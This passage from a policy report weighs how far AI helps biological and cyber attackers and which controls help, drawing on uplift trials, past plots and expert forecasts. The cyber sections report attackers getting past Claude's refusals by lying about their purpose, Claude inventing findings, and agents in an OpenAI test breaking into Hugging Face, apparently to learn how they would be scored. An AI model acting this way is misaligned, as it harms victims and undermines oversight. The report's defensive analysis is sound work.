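| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts writing plans | Internet search | Unreleased Amazon model | Material uplift in one of four areas, not biology |
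| Anthropic | Biologists writing a protocol | Earlier Claude models | Claude Mythos Preview | Fewer critical failures, no complete protocol |

Companies have added safeguards without proof of uplift. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra protection in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons, according to MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. This precaution is reasonable, but it is not trial evidence that the models provide such help.

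### Why written tests and practical trials disagree

METR (2026) notes in its lessons from the Active Site trial that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in that trial could use o3 and still mostly failed. These results are compatible because an expert who writes a test question has already identified the problem and the details that matter, while a novice whose cells are dying may not know what to ask or notice that the answer is wrong.

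Practical trials measure the user as well as the model. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined one. But people who used AI more were not clearly more successful, so extra prompting may not be enough. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey in which researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory.

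Progress is also harder to see in long projects, because a novice must pass every step to finish. Suppose a project has five steps that depend on knowledge and five that depend on skill, and a novice has a 75 per cent chance of passing each. About 6 per cent of novices would finish. If AI made the knowledge steps certain, 24 per cent would finish, four times as many, but three quarters would still fail. Novices with AI could therefore do very well on a written test even though a trial would correctly find that most of them couldn't complete the project.

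*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in written tests no longer reveal anything new about what models can do, though the hardest ones still do.

### What the trials leave out

The Active Site trial made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so the trial did not test how hard it is to obtain restricted materials. They also did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Novices without these advantages would probably succeed less often, at least in the same amount of time.

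But an attacker could take longer. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or about 156 hours, which is roughly four weeks of full-time work. Hourly pay and a completion bonus gave them a reason to attend but may not have made them as persistent as someone planning an attack. They also could not study at home or ask anyone for help. In the written trials, nobody tried to carry out the plans, so specialists had to guess whether they would work.

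The results of all the trials go out of date quickly. Developers released four new frontier models while the Active Site trial ran, according to METR, and its results appeared six months after the trial ended. Open models now trail the best closed ones by only months, so the help that participants received in 2025 is probably available to anyone who can download a model today.

### What a filter or a supplier could have prevented

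A filter can prevent only the successes that depend on AI, and five people in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks with the internet alone. In the combined statistical model, AI made completing the core tasks an estimated 1.32 times as likely. If that is right, withholding all AI help would prevent about a quarter of the successes among people who use it. If the true figure is 2.35 times, the top of the plausible range, it would prevent 57 per cent. For the computer tasks, where accuracy rose from 5 to 17 per cent with AI, the same calculation gives about 70 per cent.

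Filters therefore seem more valuable for blocking AI help with planning and design than for blocking help with laboratory work. The case for controlling materials depends much less on how much AI helps, since a supplier can refuse an order whether or not the buyer used AI. But these controls would matter more if AI helped more, because more of the people placing dangerous orders could use what they bought.

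Novices' lack of laboratory skill provides limited protection. If 6 per cent of them succeed, a hundred attempts would produce about six successes, and a single success could start an epidemic. There is no such protection when the attacker is a trained biologist. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

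Better evidence would be fairly cheap but slow to gather. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year instead of before every release, and tightening a model's safeguards if a trial finds a problem. This could work for a hosted model if a few months of extra risk are tolerable, but not for an open-weight one.

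## Case reports of plots and attacks

Court records and official investigations can show how people who intend harm get past suppliers and police, though only for a small number of cases. Laboratory trials can't show this because their volunteers don't intend to hurt anyone.

### Controls at the final act

A control at the final act stops an attack that somebody is preparing or carrying out, or reduces the damage. Criminal law and treaties forbid the attack and usually the preparations. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention. Detection means noticing the preparations or the first victims, interruption means stepping in before the attacker finishes, and attribution means working out who was responsible. Vaccines, antibiotics and software patches limit the harm whoever caused it.

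The threat of punishment deters only people who expect to be identified, so it can be no stronger than investigators' ability to attribute attacks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) recommends investing in prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience together. As the title suggests, a country that could contain an outbreak quickly would give an enemy less reason to start one. This reasoning applies to a government that weighs costs and benefits, but resilience is less likely to discourage someone who would be satisfied with a few deaths.

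### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 14. Each count includes one victim who died years later. Thousands of others needed medical treatment.

The group faced few controls. It bought chemicals through front companies, and the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force. Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until April 1995. The death penalty for murder did not deter the leaders. Police were also reluctant to investigate a religious organisation, according to a 2011 study by Richard Danzig and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security.

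The police had almost nine months to investigate between the two attacks. They first suspected a Matsumoto resident whose own wife was in a coma from the gas. By the end of 1994 they had found chemical traces near Aum's compound, and a newspaper reported the discovery on New Year's Day. The group then destroyed most of its stock, so it attacked the subway with a hurriedly made and impure batch, which probably saved many lives. But the slow investigation may also have brought the attack forward, because Aum apparently chose that moment in expectation of a police raid, which came two days after the attack.

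Aum also spent years trying to make biological weapons. It had money and trained scientists, but nobody is known to have died from these efforts. They failed because the group made technical mistakes, not because any authority stopped them. Such mistakes are a less dependable barrier if an AI model can point them out. A group with Aum's money and patience might gain more from good advice than the novices in the Active Site trial did.

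### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax bacteria to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. In 2010, the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court has tested the case against him. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The department's case therefore relies partly on other evidence.

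If the department is right, controls on materials could not have stopped Ivins, because he worked with anthrax professionally. Vetting might have helped, since a panel of psychiatrists and other experts later concluded that his history of mental illness would have ruled out a security clearance if officials had known about it.

Officials announced the first case on 4 October, after a doctor in Florida recognised the disease. The second batch of letters was postmarked 9 October, so the attacker continued after the news was public. Medical treatment did more to limit the harm. Health officials recommended antibiotics to about 10,000 people who might have inhaled the bacteria. Of the 11 patients with inhaled anthrax, five died, compared with about nine in ten in earlier American cases. At the earlier rate, about ten would have died. Because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person,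 doctors had to reach only the people exposed to the letters.

Attribution took much longer. Investigators spent years on a different scientist, and the government later agreed to pay him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Almost seven years passed between the first letters and Ivins's death, which would have been enough time for further attacks.

### A supplier's report in Texas

In February 2011, a chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas who was planning a bombing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* recounts that Aldawsari had tried to have the order sent to a freight company, which returned it and called the police. He then falsely told the supplier that he was associated with a university. When questions about the order continued, he cancelled it and placed one with another company. The FBI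 arrested him about three weeks after the supplier's report.

The report to the FBI stopped the plot. The supplier's questions had only led Aldawsari to turn to a competitor. He had bought two other ingredients two months earlier without anyone raising the alarm, so one alert supplier made up for others that had noticed nothing or had no reason for suspicion. A prosecutor said he "may well have gone undetected" if private citizens had not come forward. Laws that require sellers to report suspicious transactions are meant to make detection depend less on luck.

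Because criminal law covers preparation, the police could also act against Aldawsari before an explosion hurt anyone. A jury convicted him of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and the judge sentenced him to life in prison.

Many plots require only items that a supplier would sell without question. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a man planned to stab as many people as possible on New Year's Eve in 2025. The FBI learned of the plan because he was messaging undercover officers, and he sent them a picture of two hammers and a knife. No sensible rule on materials would have prevented him from buying these tools.

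### Attackers who consulted chatbots

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research organisation in The Hague, has counted at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which someone used generative AI (*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*). This use creates a new chance to detect a plot, because a developer that hosts its model can see what the plotter asks it.

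In the first widely reported case, a soldier blew up a vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025, causing seven minor injuries. He had fatally shot himself, so he could not be prosecuted. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition, and the sheriff called this a "game-changer", according to Carrier Management (2025). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had only given information that was already public, The Decoder reports. If so, a refusal might have delayed him by a few minutes while he used a search engine.

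Other attackers talked to a chatbot for much longer. A 16-year-old in Finland spent months using one to refine a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three classmates in May 2025, according to ASIS International. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Lawyers have entered more than 200 AI messages into evidence in the case against the accused student, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) reports that in one message, the student asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university.

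A lawsuit over the Florida shooting argues that ChatGPT should have alerted someone who could call the police (PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). It says the student also asked when the student union was busiest. Any visitor might ask that question, and a political science student might ask the one about public reaction. The two questions look much worse when they appear together and follow messages about feeling worthless. OpenAI maintains that it could not have known what the student was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general has also sued the company. If the courts impose a duty to warn, developers will have a much stronger reason to read such messages together.

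OpenAI staff flagged the account of the person who later allegedly carried out the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, and the company banned the account without telling the police (beSpacific's *Killer Apps*). The attack killed eight people in February 2026, months after the ban. An account ban stops an attack only if the attacker needs the model, and losing access to a chatbot does little to hinder someone who intends to use a gun. In a case like this, the ban would have been useful mainly as a reason to call the police.

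Monitoring conversations could also lead to the arrest of someone who never intended an attack. In October 2026, police in Sydney arrested a man who had allegedly told Claude that he would shoot children at a local daycare centre. Singh (2026) reports in *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* that Interpol had flagged the conversations. Prosecutors warned of a "catastrophic" outcome if the court released him. His lawyer called the messages a stress-induced outburst that began when he was asking Claude about an ear infection. He is charged with using a communications service to menace, harass or offend, which does not require proof that he intended to carry out a shooting.

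Developers have to choose how alarming a conversation must be before they report it, so they can't avoid both reporting harmless people and missing dangerous ones. Suppose that a chatbot has 500 million users, that one in 100,000 of them writes about attacking people in a given month, and that ten of these are serious. Reporting everyone who writes about an attack would give the police 5,000 names a month, all but ten of them harmless. Reporting only people who name a place and a weapon might cut the list to 200, but it would miss some of the ten. Checking 200 names seems clearly worthwhile to prevent a school shooting, but checking 5,000 would mean a great many police visits to people who were angry, joking or writing a novel.

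Chatbot records sometimes contain direct evidence of a user's intent, although a careful attacker would not reveal it. Most suppliers lack such evidence. Edward You, who helped develop the first American guidance on DNA screening as an FBI agent, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that officials wanted to know what people were ordering and with what intent. They made lists of dangerous sequences to address the first question but did much less about the second.

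Older methods of detection still matter a great deal. Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and allege that the teenager used AI to plan it. But the investigation began with FBI intelligence, and the teenager had allegedly posted threats on Telegram, according to The Daily Wire's *The Next Radical Shooter May Have An AI Assistant*.

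### Automated cyberattacks

In a cyberattack, no supplier can report a suspicious order, so detection depends on the AI developer, the victim and the companies that monitor networks. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. If people did only the remaining 10 to 20 per cent, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations.

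Claude is trained to refuse harmful requests, but the group got past this by deceiving it about the purpose of the work. Monitoring later detected the activity because it went on for so long. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and informed the authorities. It confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. The bans came too late for those victims, since nobody can take back stolen data, but they may have protected other targets.

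Claude's errors also hindered the group. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check the results. Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

About a year later, Google reported an attack without that human supervision. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system that found weaknesses and broke into websites, including French media, entertainment and education sites, with no person involved at any stage. Google did not name a group or a country. It inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, though an impostor could have written those comments. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) warns that hackers are moving from simple prompts to systems of many AI agents.

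A developer's ban could have done less here than it did against the espionage campaign, because the system combined leading models with others the hackers ran on their own machines.

### Patches after an attacker has found the flaw

Software patches work whichever model the attacker uses. In May 2026, Google announced that it had found a criminal group with an attack tool, apparently written with AI's help, that exploited a flaw unknown to the software's maker. According to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*, Google worked with the maker to fix the flaw before the criminals could use it on a large scale. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that the discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

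But publishing a patch also reveals to attackers that a flaw exists. The system that Google described in November used AI to turn security fixes into attacks on sites that had not yet installed them. Suppose half of the remaining unprotected sites install a patch each week. About 6 per cent of sites are still exposed if attackers need four weeks to exploit the flaw, and about 91 per cent if they need one day. Automatic updates would therefore help much more than they did when attackers were slower, although hospitals and factories often have good reasons to test an update before installing it.

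After the makers of the programming language PHP repaired two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but most of them did not work. Otto also reports that hackers exploited 22 previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. Defenders can't patch such a flaw until they learn of it. Part of the increase may come from better detection, but defenders are probably facing more of these attacks too.

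### A break-in with no human attacker

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack it. METR's investigation, published the following month, found that about 700 agents joined in. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

There was no attacker for criminal law to deter, and a customer check would have found only OpenAI. Containment, monitoring and the victim's security were the controls that mattered. The law can still influence the company that runs the agents. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

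### Plots that never enter the record

Every case above became known because somebody died, somebody was caught or a company chose to publish. This makes late controls look more important than they may be. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who consider an attack, fear of prison or the difficulty of the work puts off 60 before they do anything, and another 25 give up when a supplier refuses an order. The police catch ten, and five succeed. The public record would contain 15 cases, ten of them stopped by the police, but not the 85 people stopped by deterrence, difficulty or suppliers.

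Case reports would show no trace of deterrence whether controls had deterred people or only two people had ever considered an attack and neither was deterred. Counting cases can't distinguish these situations, so the absence of a known plot in which someone used AI to build a biological weapon is compatible both with effective controls and with very few people wanting to try.

People who get caught are also likely to be less careful than people who don't. Aldawsari gave a supplier a false story that it could check. A trained scientist with a real laboratory would have had a better one. Case reports can miss established armed groups too, since they may operate where police rarely make arrests. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram, the jihadist group based in Nigeria, uses AI in combat and daily operations. Researchers learned about such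 uses by interviewing militants. The ICCT's count would miss them because it covers only Europe and North America.

AI developers also miss some cases. Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. Reports from AI companies will therefore over-represent attackers who chose a hosted model over an open-weight one.

The selection problem can also exaggerate the role of AI. Small Wars Journal (2025) found a notable rise in attackers' use of AI for planning during 2025, but far more people of every kind were using chatbots by then, and police now know to look for the messages. If half of all young adults use a chatbot, roughly half of young attackers will have used one too, even if it made no difference to any attack. To show that AI mattered, investigators would need to establish what the attacker learned from the chatbot and could not easily have found elsewhere,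 and published accounts rarely include this.

### When punishment is too late

The threat of punishment seems to do little in several situations. The Las Vegas attacker did not intend to survive. The anthrax investigation took years to settle on a suspect, and Google could not name the hackers behind the automated attack. China is unlikely to hand over people who spied on its behalf. Aum's leaders expected the police and attacked anyway. Longer prison sentences would probably have changed nothing in any of these cases.

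Punishment is still useful against frequent crimes that each do modest harm, such as fraud and most hacking for money. The criminals want to stay free to enjoy their profits, and police who miss the first offence may catch them after a later one. Arresting one hacker can then protect many future victims. This does not work for an epidemic, because a single offence can cause mass harm before police make an arrest.

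Laws against preparation avoid part of the problem, as the Texas case shows, but they work only if someone notices the preparation. For a biological attack, that might be a DNA supplier, an AI developer, a colleague or an undercover officer. If they all miss it, only public health measures remain. If infections double every three days, finding the outbreak two weeks earlier would mean about one twenty-fifth as many infections when the response begins. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat the Covid-19 pandemic as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring systems.

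Vaccines take even longer. Regulators first authorised a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was very fast by historical standards. Antibiotics could limit the harm from the anthrax letters within days because doctors already had them and anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. Defenders might have neither advantage against a new contagious virus.

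## Expert forecasts and surveys

No AI-assisted epidemic has happened, so researchers can't study which control would have stopped one. They have instead asked experts how likely such an epidemic is and how much particular controls would help. The answers are the only evidence that directly compares controls on AI models with controls on DNA, but they are judgements rather than observations.

### A forecast with and without controls

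The best-known study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who had done very well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. The institute asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without any assumptions about AI and then assuming it had reached certain capabilities.

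| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with controls on both AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The controls on AI models would require developers to keep the weights of frontier models closed and to protect the models against jailbreaks. The control on DNA was a legal requirement in major economies for suppliers to screen customers and orders.

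The institute's list of key findings mentions the jailbreak protection but not the condition that weights stay closed. This is a serious omission because jailbreak protection does not address the risk from open models. The estimate of 0.4 per cent therefore applies only if publishing a frontier model's weights is banned, which no country currently does. Mandatory screening is a more realistic assumption, though it might still cover less than the 80 per cent of suppliers that IFP considers necessary.

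### Calculating the risk reduction

The relative risk reduction is the fall in risk divided by the risk without the controls:

(1.25 − 0.4) ÷ 1.25 = 68%

Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would fall from about 12 per cent to about 4 per cent.

The experts put the risk at 0.3 per cent without the assumed AI capability, so the capability accounts for 0.95 percentage points of the 1.25 per cent. The controls reduce that added risk to 0.1 points, a cut of about 89 per cent. This figure is more informative about safeguards on AI models than about screening, because some of screening's benefit may come from reducing the original 0.3 per cent.

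The better-known estimate of 1.5 per cent assumes a high score on a test, while the estimate with controls assumes that half of non-experts can make a virus. It would therefore be a mistake to calculate the reduction from 1.5 per cent, which gives 73 per cent.

The institute's summary charts the effect of each control alone, which is what policymakers would most like to know, but gives a number only for the combination. That number is compatible with very different separate effects. If the controls on models and the screening law were equally strong and worked independently, either one alone would cut the risk by about 43 per cent, from 1.25 to 0.71 per cent. But one alone could also cut it to 0.45 per cent, with the other adding almost nothing.

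A reduction calculated from medians can also differ from what most experts expect. Suppose three experts estimate the risk without controls at 0.1, 1.25 and 5 per cent, and the risk with controls at 0.1, 0.4 and 5 per cent. The median falls by 68 per cent, although two of the three experts think the controls would not reduce the risk.

### Conditions and causes

A conditional estimate does not isolate the effect of its condition. The institute asked experts to suppose that AI matched the virologists by early 2026. An expert who had expected this after 2030 would conclude that AI in general was advancing much faster than they had thought, and might raise the estimate for that reason as well. Similarly, if major economies require DNA screening, their governments probably also pay more attention to laboratory safety and disease surveillance. If the experts took this into account, the fall to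 0.4 per cent exaggerates the effect of the controls themselves.

The estimate is also higher for the test than for the practical ability, which is odd because the danger would seem much greater if half of all non-experts could make a live virus than if an AI model did well on written questions. The two medians are close enough for the difference to be chance, but they should probably have been far apart. Perhaps many respondents had a rough figure in mind for "AI becomes very good at biology" and gave it for several scenarios.

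### A threshold crossed early

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey ended, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched them. TIME reported that AI could now make human-caused pandemics five times more likely, based on the experts' estimate that this capability would raise the risk from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent.

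People may not revise their forecasts as they said they would. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later study in which the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. By then o3 had passed the test, but the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the panel was different, with more superforecasters, and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that experts came to see the risk as five times higher when AI passed the test.

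The two surveys' estimates are closer on practical skill. The later panel put the risk at 1.3 per cent if half of the novices in a trial could complete the core laboratory tasks, and the first panel put it at 1.25 per cent under a similar assumption. The same institute ran both surveys, and the field is small, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues could check how well forecasters predicted the results of the Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory, but nobody can yet check the same people's forecasts of an epidemic in 2028.

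| Group | Predicted success with internet only | Predicted success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, although they knew the most about the work. None of them was among the 15 most accurate forecasters. There were only 17 virologists, so this may not be a general pattern, but specialists can easily forget how hard a task is for a beginner.

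Forecasters have therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on a difficult test and overestimated how much it would help a novice with laboratory work. Correcting these two mistakes would move a forecast of the danger in opposite directions.

After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This is a sensible response to a single trial of models that were already out of date.

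The spread of the original answers is more worrying. A quarter of the forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.005 per cent or less (at most one epidemic every 20,000 years), and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more (at least one every century). The range narrowed in the second survey, but by then the participants had also seen each other's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything about the danger.

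### A model built from smaller estimates

Another approach is to divide the risk into parts and estimate each one. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this with a six-parameter model that covers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. The parameters include how many people have the necessary skills, how many of them would try in a given year, and how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic. A reader who disagrees with the result can trace the disagreement to a specific parameter.

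Righetti estimates that AI able to coach people through both laboratory work and planning would raise the yearly risk from 0.15 to about 1 per cent without further safeguards. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. These results resemble the Forecasting Research Institute's, but the institute helped run the review, and people who have just read one estimate tend to stay close to it.

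Even one person's estimate can be very uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the risk with such AI runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent. The bottom of that range equals the central estimate without such AI, so the model is consistent with AI making little difference.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also has experts estimate the parts of a risk model, and adds a simulated panel of AI models. The panel is easy to rerun whenever a new AI model appears, but agreement among its estimates is weak evidence if the models share limitations.

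### How experts rank measures for AI developers

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts rated how well each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Eight measures got high ratings and were often among the ten chosen.

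| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work, depending on the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside review of how developers test models | 63–83% |
| Risk committees and similar internal structures | 59–79% |
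| Limits on risk or capability that trigger a halt | 51–78% |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Most of these measures help people discover a danger but don't block anything. Only filters act on an individual user's request. The list does not include registration of large training runs (a control on compute), advanced security for model weights, or know-your-customer checks.

This is weak evidence against those three controls, because the eight measures had to win majority support for every kind of risk, which favours general measures over specialised ones. Protecting weights from theft, for example, could be very valuable against biological attacks but do almost nothing about biased hiring software.

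The survey also doesn't rank DNA screening or hospital preparedness, because it listed only measures for AI developers to take. The researchers told the experts to assume that the law would require every measure, companies would implement it properly and a capable regulator would supervise them, so the answers don't show whether a measure could be enforced. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully consider costs either. An expert could therefore agree that a measure would reduce a risk but still oppose it.

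More than a third of the experts left even the most popular choice, independent audits, out of their top ten. Small differences in the ranking mean little, since each percentage would be uncertain by about ten points either way even if the 76 people were a random sample. They were not a random sample, because the researchers invited 303 people they considered relevant, and a quarter of them completed the survey. About six worked in industry and about twelve specialised in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

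Scientists who build biological AI tools may be just as divided. Rosetta Commons (2025), a network of laboratories that develop protein-modelling software, surveyed its community and told the US government not to expect a consensus on the best approach. The options included compute thresholds, limits on training data, refusals, restricted access and more institutional oversight.

### The 2026 survey of 272 experts

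*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent survey of 272 experts, held in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and can then change their answers. For weapons and cyberattacks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 was 21 per cent if governments and companies carried on as before, and 12 per cent if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

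Nobody can attribute this reduction to a particular control. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, so one expert may have imagined better filters while another imagined an international treaty.

For most risks, the experts assigned the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned comparatively little to the companies that supply chips, cloud computing and data. This fits controls on weights and outputs better than controls on compute, but responsibility in the survey covered who ought to act and who contributes to the harm, as well as who can prevent it. The survey listed only AI industry participants, AI users, the public and the authorities, so it left out DNA suppliers.

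The figure of 21 per cent is much higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's baseline, which comes to about 1.5 per cent over five years. Much of the gap arises because Saeri and colleagues asked a broader question. They included cyberattacks and every kind of weapon, and counted either a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. A severe cyberattack could cause such a loss without killing anyone.

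The answer format may also have raised the estimates. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, with catastrophe at the top. Someone who had no idea and divided it equally would give catastrophe 20 per cent, almost exactly the average for weapons and cyberattacks. This might help explain why the experts saw at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe from each of the 24 risks in the survey, even with efforts to reduce them.

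### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Older forecasts of terrorism give little reason to trust such forecasts. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts saw a 50 per cent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2006 and 2007, so whether the forecast attack happened depends on how much chlorine a bomb must contain to count as a chemical attack. Even a clear outcome would be little evidence of whether a single forecast of 50 per cent was accurate.

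Forecasts of epidemics are even harder to check. Ten years without such an epidemic would barely help to distinguish a yearly risk of 1.5 per cent from one of 0.3 per cent, because the chance of such a decade is 86 per cent in the first case and 97 per cent in the second.

The choice of experts could also change a survey's median forecast, even without new evidence. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* describes an earlier Delphi study of 59 people. Those trained as biologists often thought an attack less likely than the others did, and those over 50 thought it more likely than younger participants did.

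Relative estimates may be more reliable than absolute ones. If an expert overstates every risk tenfold, the percentage reduction in risk from a control stays the same. That helps a government compare controls, but it also needs an estimate of the absolute risk to decide whether a control is worth its cost.

Some decisions would be the same even if the forecasts were very wrong. Reducing the yearly risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent would save at least 850 lives a year on average, if each epidemic killed 100,000 people. Righetti's figures imply a value of about $8 million per life, so the benefit would be about $7 billion a year worldwide, or $700 million if the forecasters overstated the risk tenfold. The smaller benefit might still exceed the cost of DNA screening, which is fairly cheap, but it might not outweigh the losses to hospitals, researchers and companies that could no longer get new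 open-weight models.
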